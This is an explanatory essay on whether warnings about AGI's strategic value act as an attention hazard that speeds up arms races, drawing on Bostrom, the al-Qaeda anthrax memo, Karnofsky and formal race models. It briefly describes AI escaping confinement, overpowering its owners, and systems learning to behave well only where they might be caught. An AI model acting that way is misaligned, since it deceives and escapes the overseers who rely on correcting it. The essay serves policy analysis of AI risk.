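# Attention hazards from publicizing the strategic importance of AGI

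## What an attention hazard is, and why AGI may be one

An attention hazard is a risk of harm from drawing attention to something, even when it is no secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways in which true information can hurt people. In artificial intelligence, the worry is that warnings about the technology may encourage people to build it. People who argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, would be dangerous usually have to argue first that it would be powerful. A government or an investor may believe it would be powerful but overlook the danger (a mishearing that the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky has described), and start building it.

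If the worry is right, some of the people most concerned about AGI have helped speed up its development. But if people kept quiet because of a mistaken worry, governments and the public would have less time to prepare, with no benefit.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. He classified these hazards by how the information spreads and, separately, by the kind of harm it does. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable developer needs. One example is the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb, and Bostrom added that merely demonstrating a working bomb encourages others to try to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing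 attention to particular data or ideas, even though all of them may already be in the open literature.

Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a danger can add risk because it helps attackers choose a method. Somebody who wants to do harm has countless possible methods, most of them poor, and cannot investigate them all. Public worry among experts narrows the search, since experts tend to worry about the methods they believe would succeed. For instance, a country that concentrates its defensive planning on viral attack signals to its enemies that viruses deserve a closer look than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders are at finding their own weakest points, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

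So "it was already public" is a weak defence. Even long after a fact is published, further discussion can raise its salience, meaning how prominent it is in the minds of people who could act on it.

Trying to hide information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, by Bostrom's account a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm. An idea can therefore be an attention hazard and still be worth publicizing.

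### The al-Qaeda memo

In a message dated 15 April 1999 to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that despite the extreme danger of biological and chemical weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He wrote that the enemy had done this "by repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply with easily available materials". The message was among the files on two computers that the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they had been looted from Atef's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reprint a translation of the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

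The rest of the message seems to illustrate Bostrom's argument from the searcher's point of view. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on the subject and followed its references to articles in journals such as *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. He proposed looking for a specialist as the fastest and cheapest way forward. The book and articles were not secret, and al-Zawahiri, a physician, could have gone to a medical library years earlier, but the warnings gave him a reason to go. The programme began the following month on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

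Al-Zawahiri did not say which warnings these were. A likely candidate is a television appearance in November 1997, in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same quantity of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Osama bin Laden had also declared acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memo. These accounts are compatible, since the group may already have wanted weapons of mass destruction and then become interested in a particular kind because of American warnings. The memo is still unusually good evidence of what caught the leaders' attention, because it was a private message between two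 of them, with no outside audience to impress.

Milton Leitenberg (2009) argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* that overheated American talk had provoked al-Qaeda's effort to make a biological weapon, and that if a terrorist group ever succeeds with one, much of the blame will fall on the scaremongers. But Leitenberg also called the effort extremely incompetent. A Pakistani microbiologist working for al-Zawahiri never obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Qaeda abandoned its Kandahar laboratory after the invasion without having produced a weapon. The warnings were also partly wrong in suggesting that the materials were easy to get.

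A second case involved no exaggeration. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Japan concluded from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and then developed and used its own in the Second World War. If that reading is right, even banning a weapon can suggest to others that it is useful.

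### What makes AGI a candidate

Applying the idea to AI requires three more terms. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people who expect AGI expect superintelligence to follow it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A race here means a contest in which rivals speed up, often neglecting safety, because each fears that another will get there first.

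The attention hazard concerns the promise of a decisive strategic advantage from AGI, rather than interest in AI generally. A government can spend heavily on AI for hospitals, factories and drones without believing in that promise. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* coins the term "DSA-AI" for the kind of system through which the United States might gain such an advantage, arguing that the promise of this system in particular fuels the arms race.

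The audience also differs from al-Qaeda in that it does not set out to hurt anyone, since governments want security and investors want returns. Bostrom's typology covers such cases. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens an opponent, and a development hazard arises when progress in some field brings danger regardless of who is competing with whom. An American official who worries about Beijing hearing that AGI is decisive fears an enemy hazard. A researcher who doubts that anyone could control AGI fears a development hazard, and sees an American crash programme as no better than a Chinese one. The two can agree that AGI is hazardous to talk about but disagree about who should not hear about it.

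Bostrom's search argument still applies when the audience changes. A defence ministry or an investment fund chooses among fusion, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and many other technologies. When experts single out one of them as a possible end of human control, they in effect rank it above the others, and it is hard to give the warning without doing so. Bostrom's own paper describes AGI as an existential risk and explains the risk by listing a superintelligence's powers. It could talk its way out of confinement, direct robots and develop new technologies.

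How much such a ranking adds depends on who hears it. Lewis and colleagues argue that publicizing easily found information does little damage when the potential misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it already or will soon find it. When the misusers are many and unsophisticated, they might not have the insight on their own. By that rule, AGI looks fairly safe to discuss, since only a handful of states and very rich companies can afford to pursue it at the frontier. But great powers already have money, engineers and chips, so deciding that AGI matters may be the only step missing, whereas al-Qaeda lacked the means even after its attention was drawn. The right person in a large bureaucracy may also not have noticed AGI's importance, even if the organization is sophisticated.

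### The worry as a chain of four claims

It is easier to test the worry when it is broken into steps:

1. The audience does not yet see AGI as decisive.
2. The message changes that.
3. The audience responds by building AGI, or by building it faster.
4. The building makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.

The worry is justified only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, granted the ones before it, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance (0.7 to the fourth power), so mild doubt about each claim amounts to serious doubt overall. The claims are also matters of degree. A warning that brings a race forward by six months does less harm than one that starts a race nobody would otherwise have run. In the al-Qaeda case, the warnings alerted a group that had been unaware, and the group started a programme, but the programme came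 to nothing.

The evidence about what the audience already believed is historical, based on when investors and officials took an interest in AGI and whom they had been listening to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China in AI to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. Belief in AGI specifically as a decisive prize seems to have come later. By 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, so the government would learn less from a warning about AGI's strategic importance than it would have ten years earlier.

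It is harder to establish whether the message persuaded officials, because they were also reacting to the technology itself. Key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the same period, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in American policy circles, along with the expectation that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly. When an official encounters an essay and a product demonstration in the same months, it is difficult to tell afterwards which had the effect. Testimony like al-Zawahiri's helps, because the listener says what changed his mind. Even proof that officials in Washington believed the race story would not by itself show that safety advocates were responsible, since Transformer documents that companies seeking contracts or lighter regulation have promoted it for years.

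**Whether persuasion leads to building.** A government convinced that AGI is decisive has options besides building it, including regulating its own companies, negotiating, or holding back a rival. In October 2022, for example, the Biden administration tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. Budgets, chip policy, data-centre spending and official plans are better evidence of whether a government is trying to build AGI than speeches about winning. This evidence is mixed. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading applications through industry.

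Part of the evidence on whether building AGI does net harm comes from formal models. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that, under most assumptions, races in which a small lead settles more of the outcome are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, and sometimes more so. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing also increases nuclear instability and weakens the prospects for technical safety research. Bostrom's discussion of military research gives even the leading country a reason for restraint. If secrets leak faster as the gap between leader and follower widens, a leader who speeds up may gain no extra lead, and both countries then get more destructive weapons sooner.

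The opposing view is that attention also produces restraint. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that even good plans for making AI safe can't proceed until politicians take the problem seriously, and that political will is what provides more time. On that view, a warning that prompts some additional AI development could still be worthwhile if it causes more caution than acceleration.

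### When the alarm is false

Bostrom limited the concept to true information. This restriction matters for AGI because it is far from settled that the first builder would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting views on whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could dominate the losers. If the sceptics are right, the message that AGI is decisive is false and therefore, strictly speaking, not an attention hazard. It can still start a race if governments believe it.

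The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom calls this fear reasonable at the time, though it turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought he had been justified in joining, but considered it a moral failure that he did not reconsider once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. The scientists were wrong about the rival but right about the weapon, and an alarm about AGI could be wrong about either. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) accordingly treats the race narrative as a source of risk distinct from an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

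There is also a half-true version, which many people who warn about AGI have in mind. AGI may be enormously powerful but beyond its builder's control, in which case nobody would hold that power. An audience that takes in only the first point would then be right that AGI is powerful but wrong to conclude that whoever builds it would hold that power.

These cases call for different remedies. Evidence about what a rival is doing, or about how little a lead would be worth, can correct a false alarm. If the danger comes from partial information, Bostrom suggests providing more information, which for AGI means making the difficulty of controlling it as vivid as its power. Neither remedy helps if whoever builds AGI first could control it and gain a decisive advantage, because even an audience that understood the message perfectly would still have a reason to race.

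## How a warning about AGI becomes a reason to build it

*Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) tells a story about how spreading the word about AI could go badly. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI needs to convey that (a) AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and (b) building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The speaker starts with (a) because the friend won't care about (b) without accepting some version of (a). But (a) is also easier to understand, and the friend may accept it before (b) has sunk in. In the story, the friend decides that the people or countries he likes must build powerful AI first, and goes to help them do it as fast as possible. He bases this decision on (a), which the speaker also believes, so there is no factual error to correct.

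Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in "multiple significant instances", but said he shouldn't give examples. He worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, because he thought their culture was preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. He imagined their reaction as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". They seemed to him much less interested in dangers to the whole world, such as pandemics.

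Nobody can check these claims without the examples. A listener who starts an AI project is also easier to notice than one who becomes more careful, so even several real cases would not show how often warnings backfire.

### Competition and caution

The friend in the story has adopted what Karnofsky (2021) calls the competition frame, in which the main question is whether the right or the wrong people will build powerful AI first. In the caution frame, the main question is whether everyone will lose because somebody was hasty. *How to make the best of the most important century?* points out that the two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone in the competition frame might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a company with wise leaders. Someone in the caution frame might discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and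 try to build trust between the major powers.

These frames closely match strategic-prize framing, which presents AGI as a source of power that goes to whoever builds it first, and shared-threat framing, which presents it as a danger to everyone, including whoever builds it. But Karnofsky's frames are ways of seeing the problem, while a framing is a way a speaker chooses to present AGI. In the story, the speaker meant to present a shared threat but conveyed only part of that, and in effect presented a strategic prize. Karnofsky's caution frame is also a little broader than the threat of runaway AI, since it includes the danger that rival groups of humans, each with obedient AI, would rush to gain power and lock in their own values.

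Karnofsky expected most people to drift towards competition by default. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more exciting than helping everybody avoid an impersonal mistake, and people tend to be overconfident about which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company or country can also be lucrative. Falling behind a frightening rival is also easier to imagine than an AI with goals of its own, which sounds like science fiction.

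The researcher Katja Grace has found the danger easier to explain. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she could not remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling consistent with her experience, in which 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a make-up artist has no AI programme to fund and gives up nothing by agreeing, whereas the listeners in Karnofsky's story can act on (a) and would have to give something up if they accepted (b).

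A listener can also understand both points and still want to hurry. Karnofsky, who took both frames seriously, noted that a cautious person might want one country to get far enough ahead to be able to slow down later.

### Why "dangerous" sounds like "powerful"

Karnofsky thought that leaving out (a) and saying only that AI is dangerous carried similar risks, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". That isn't true of every danger. The danger of asbestos, for example, doesn't give armies a reason to want it. But people who warn about AGI describe abilities, such as outwitting its operators and defeating attempts to stop it, that a military might want to use against an enemy.

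The warning may even hint at how to build AGI. Arguments that AGI would be deadly often assume that researchers will find methods that work across many fields and produce large jumps in ability. An ambitious researcher could take that assumption as advice about what to look for.

Someone who hears that AGI is dangerous still has to decide who would get hurt. If he assumes that the builder will stay in control, he will see AGI as a weapon that endangers only other people.

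In April 2026, Anthropic was restricting access to its model Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that some US government agencies then wanted access. One administration official accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", adding, "They're succeeding." Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was using the model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

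This example is only partly like Karnofsky's story. The agencies wanted to use a finished model, probably largely for defence, since other organizations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for weaknesses. The agencies may also have been responding more to the model's abilities than to Anthropic's warnings about them. Most importantly, the warnings were about what hackers could do with Mythos, so an agency that trusted itself with the model could believe every warning and want access even more.

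### What the listener believes about control

A self-interested government's response to a warning about AGI depends largely on its beliefs about whether AGI would be decisive, whether its builder could control it, and whether a rival is pursuing it.

| Is AGI decisive? | Can its builder control it? | Is a rival pursuing it? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Race |
| Yes | Yes | No | Build it, with less hurry |
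| Yes | No | Yes | Hold back, and try to stop or persuade the rival |
| Yes | No | No | Hold back, and try to keep others from starting |
| No | Either | Either | Treat AI like any other industry |

If AGI is decisive, whether a government builds it or holds back depends on whether the government believes it can control AGI, even when there is a rival. Its belief about the rival affects only how fast it builds or what kind of diplomacy it tries. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. A city can't learn whether its own horse holds treasure or soldiers by watching another city haul one in. Grace wrote in *Time* that somebody can win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

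Real governments are unlikely to be certain either way, and then the rival matters more. Grace's 2022 essay includes a simple game that makes this precise. Each of two players can build AI at a cost of 1. If either builds, there is some probability *p* of a disaster that costs both players 10. If they survive and only one of them has built, that player takes 10 from the other. Grace set *p* at 50 percent and found that each player should copy the other, but the same payoffs can be worked out for any *p*:

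- If the rival holds back, building is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, and holding back is worth 0. Building is better when *p* is below 45 percent.
- If the rival builds, building too is worth −1 − 10*p*, and holding back is worth −10. Building is better when *p* is below 90 percent.

If the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, a player should always build. Above 90 percent, a player should never build, and in between it depends on whether the rival builds. Grace stressed that the numbers are made up and that the harm from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the harm is set at 100 instead of 10, the first threshold falls to about 8 percent, but the second stays at 90 because the disaster is equally likely in this game whether one player builds or both do, so holding back while a rival builds prevents nothing. A government that takes the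 danger seriously may therefore be quick to hold back when nobody else is building, but need to be nearly certain of disaster before holding back when somebody is. The second threshold would be lower if an extra competitor made everyone more careless.

Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar gap. It treats catastrophe as equally bad for both competing states, but the attention hazard arises partly because one listener takes the danger more seriously than another. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, a state prefers to pause only if the harm from catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely when the rival also pauses, or about 8.9 times when the rival races.

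A government could even accept a substantial risk of extinction and build anyway. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90 percent sure that it can control it. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, accepting a 10 percent chance of disaster to avoid a 20 percent chance. A warning that raised its estimate of the risk of losing control from zero to 10 percent would not have changed its decision, but one that raised it to 30 percent would have.

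The example works only if defeat is as bad as extinction. But when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the beliefs in the table's first row fit together badly. Superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and such rapid growth is also when the builder is most likely to lose control. And if it could overpower the armed forces of a great power, it could presumably overpower its owner's forces if it escaped. On this argument, the more strongly someone believes that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, the less confident they should be that the builder could control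 it. But a listener has to think about control to notice this, and the friend in Karnofsky's story hasn't yet done so.

Experts disagree about the risk, so they can't settle the question for the listener either. Karnofsky's 2021 essay cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, on the existential risk from AI systems that don't do what their makers intend. Answers ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent. A minister who wants to build AGI can therefore find a knowledgeable person who thinks it will be easy to control.

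A listener who starts out cautious may not stay cautious. Karnofsky feared that as training made AI systems misbehave less often, people would conclude that the safety problem was solved, when the systems had only learned to behave well where somebody might catch them. Meanwhile, each more capable system would strengthen the belief that AI is powerful.

### The objections of 2017

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued about this inference in 2017. The post *To play devil's advocate is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk* argued that anyone who believes AI is risky must also believe it is powerful. It added that governments did not yet have large teams working on AI, and that spreading news of the danger might start an arms race. The earlier *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* relates a friend's suggestion that governments might start racing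 sooner if they took the idea of AI arms races seriously.

One objection was that advocates publicize the risk of AI, not its capability. A more careful version was that a warning raises awareness of both, but so many people already cared about AI in general that a little more attention hardly mattered. The reply was that only a small fraction of them thought about AGI, and that the establishment was probably still jaded from earlier waves of AI hype that had ended in disappointment. If so, a warning could still change what powerful people believed about AGI, even though everybody had heard of AI.

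The same discussion illustrates how hard it is to publicize the risk of AGI without also publicizing its power. A commenter who claimed to be an AI researcher had read the arguments, found them unconvincing, and wanted to see working code for an AI that somebody could have built by accident and that could have cataclysmic consequences. Such a demonstration might well have convinced the commenter of the danger, but only by proving that AI was powerful, which others could have taken as a reason to build it.

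Still, the objection is partly right, because some warnings are much less likely than others to make building AGI sound appealing. Karnofsky recommended emphasizing that AI could turn on the people who build it, which gives the listener a reason to go slowly.

Another objection was that political leaders who understood AGI might cooperate instead of racing. Sceptics replied that atomic scientists had campaigned against a nuclear arms race and failed to prevent it, though they admitted that this was a single case. The comparison is also imperfect, because governments could reasonably expect to control their own bombs (the first row of the table), while leaders might doubt that they could control AGI. Grace compares building AGI under those conditions to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because they know it would be bad for them. If AI were as clearly bad for its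 builder, spreading good information might be enough. That seems right for leaders who are nearly certain of disaster, but those who think it merely possible would still worry about their rivals.

Another proposal was to warn only the people close to building AGI. They already believed it was possible and worth having, so a warning would teach them only that it was dangerous. But a public warning might reach some of them more efficiently and be more convincing. A different participant wondered whether it would be better if world leaders kept finding AGI ridiculous until researchers knew how to make it safe.

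Karnofsky disagreed with the argument that efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI. Without those efforts, he pictured a world with almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. That world might have more time before anyone built dangerous AI, but he thought it would be worse on balance. His judgement is reasonable, since extra time does little good if nobody uses it to prepare, but nobody can check it. It also covers all the warnings together. The early ones may have done more good than harm because they created a field of research, but the same may not be true of another briefing for defence officials who take away only (a).

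## How belief in a decisive prize turns into a race

Suppose two governments believe that whichever of them builds AGI first could dominate the other. Neither wants a catastrophe, and both know that haste makes one more likely. They may still hurry, because each fears losing to the other more than it fears the extra risk. Formal models of technology races make this reasoning precise and help identify what makes a race more dangerous.

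### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

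A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A belief that AGI is a decisive prize would raise *e*, because a government that expects the winner to dominate everyone else has much more to fear from a rival's success than one that sees AI as an ordinary industry.

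The effect of enmity is easiest to see when two teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The other team can overtake only by dropping its safety level to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The two values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level at which the leader is secure. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) is therefore secure only at a safety level of 0.3 or lower, which means at least a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

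The table below gives the probability of disaster in the model when *μ* is 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

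More teams usually means more danger. If five equal teams compete and nobody knows who is ahead, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it loses little by lowering its own safety level. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know who is ahead, which they called a special case of an information hazard. This differs from the attention hazard that worries people who warn about AGI, because every team in the model already knows how valuable the AI would be and how likely it is to cause a disaster. The teams cut corners anyway, so a race can happen without anybody misunderstanding the warning the way the friend in Karnofsky's story did. Explaining the danger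 better might not be enough to stop one.

### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; the published version of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*) adds luck. In its model of a race between two states, a decisiveness parameter determines how reliably the state with the better performance wins. At a decisiveness of 0, each state wins half the time. At 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time.

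(Decisiveness in this sense is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns what the winner can do after the race. A race could be mostly luck and still have an enormous prize.)

More decisive races are mostly more dangerous in this model, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved this for states that know at most their own capability. For states that also know each other's capabilities, they proved only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one that is almost pure luck.

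The history of the atomic bomb suggests how growing confidence that a weapon is feasible can encourage a race to build it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible and of how long it would take. The United States spent 0.4 percent of its GDP on the Manhattan Project in 1944, and later tested the bomb despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. If the comparison holds, persuading a government that AGI is near and that researchers know how to build it could encourage a race, even if the government already thought AGI would be powerful.

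If revealing capabilities shows rivals that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. If it shows them that they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above that. *Racing to the Precipice* had assumed infinite decisiveness, which explains why openness looked worse there.

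Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when it was nearly level with the United States, and Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to let proceed slowly. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Nikita Khrushchev tried to discourage the United States by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he didn't back this up. The US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, it already had 40.

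These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. The missile race is also an awkward example, since it was largely about the number of missiles, while the model is about neglecting safety to be first with a new technology. Still, it shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, even between countries that already agree on what the weapon is worth.

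The model predicts a higher risk of disaster if the loser's technology can also cause one. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer. This assumption seems realistic for AGI, since a country that finished second would probably not switch its system off.

### What a warning does to a two-sided contest

Neither model has a separate term for the size of the prize, so neither directly shows what happens when a warning makes AGI seem both more valuable and more dangerous. This reference illustrates that case below with its own example, using made-up numbers.

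Two rivals each choose how much effort, *x*, to put into building AGI. Their total effort is *X*. Each gets:

*V* · *x*/*X* − *m* · *X* − *x*

The first term is the perceived value of the prize, *V*, times the side's chance of winning it, which equals its share of the total effort. The second is the loss each side expects from a shared disaster, where *m* is the expected loss per unit of total effort. The last term is the cost of the side's own effort.

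A side keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in no more than it costs. An extra unit costs 1 + *m*, and when the rivals are equal it brings in *V*/(2*X*). Setting these equal gives a total effort of *X* = *V*/(2(1 + *m*)). Each side contributes half of this, or *V*/(4(1 + *m*)).

| What the rivals come to believe | *V* | *m* | Effort by each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 100 | 0.25 | 20 |
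| The danger is twice as great | 100 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| The prize is twice as great | 200 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Both are twice as great | 200 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| The prize is twice as great and the danger six times | 200 | 1.5 | 20 |

If the perceived danger, *m*, starts at 0.25, a warning that doubles both the perceived prize and *m* raises effort by two thirds. Effort rises because each side weighs the whole prize against its own costs as well as the danger, and the warning leaves those other costs unchanged. When the perceived prize doubles, *m* must rise sixfold, to 1.5, to keep effort where it was. If people are already very worried, with *m* starting at 10, the same warning raises effort by only about 5 percent.

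The warning changes the rivals' beliefs about the danger without changing the danger itself. If the true value of *m* was 0.25 all along, the loss each side should expect from disaster rises from 10 to 16.7, only because both are working harder.

A warning can also attract new competitors. With the starting beliefs, a third competitor raises total effort by a third, from 40 to 53.3, even though each of the original two does slightly less than before.

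Both of the original rivals would gain from a truce. If each halved its effort to 10, their chances of winning would stay the same and each would get 35 instead of 20. But either could then get about 39 by secretly raising its effort to 18, so promises alone may not end a race.

The example has several limits:

- It treats all effort as dangerous, while real developers can spend some of it on safety.
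- It never recommends stopping. If a rival did nothing, a tiny effort would win the whole prize at almost no risk, so even an enormous *m* shrinks effort without ending it. This would be wrong if a small project could cause a full-sized disaster.
- It assumes equal rivals who choose once, at the same time, and who can't negotiate, spy or sabotage.
- It ignores the money that AI earns before anyone reaches AGI, which gives companies a reason to build even if they don't believe in the prize.

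The example may also understate how alarm spreads. If a warning convinces only one side that the prize has doubled, that side raises its effort to 35.6 and the other reduces its effort to 17.8, because competing has become less worthwhile. A real government that saw its rival's spending surge might instead conclude that the rival had information it lacked, and raise its own estimate of the prize.

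### Why racing might defeat itself

In the truce just described, each side does better by cheating whether or not the other cheats. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman deny that a race to superintelligence is one. *The Manhattan Trap* grants the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and tries to show that those assumptions make racing a mistake. The argument runs as follows:

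1. Superintelligence would give the first state that built it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States know this, act rationally, and care most about their own survival.
3. A state that saw a rival building superintelligence would therefore have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished.
4. If the project survived, its builder might lose control of a system able to defeat great powers.
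5. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country too.
6. So every state should prefer that nobody races, and should hold back if it trusts its rivals to do the same.

Katzke and Futerman support the step about attack by considering how the United States might race without provoking one. If China hadn't noticed that superintelligence matters, there would be no Chinese project to beat. Working in secret would be difficult because data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide. If China didn't attack because it expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because China would erase the American lead if it could steal the work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

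War is probably the most doubtful of the three dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. A warning that convinced policymakers would remove that protection. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of war would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

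Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, there is less reason to attack a rival's project and also less reason to race, because the winner wouldn't have a decisive advantage.

Step 4 relies on the earlier point that AI that improves fast enough to secure a decisive lead is also the hardest to control. Racing makes it even harder to control by drawing people and computing power away from safety.

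Step 5 counters the idea that a democracy should win in order to protect democracy. A secret, hurried project would escape most public oversight. Whichever company, official or agency controlled the result would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. Laws and careful design might prevent a coup, but they would take time to work out. Unlike the other dangers, this one might not deter a leader who expected to be in control.

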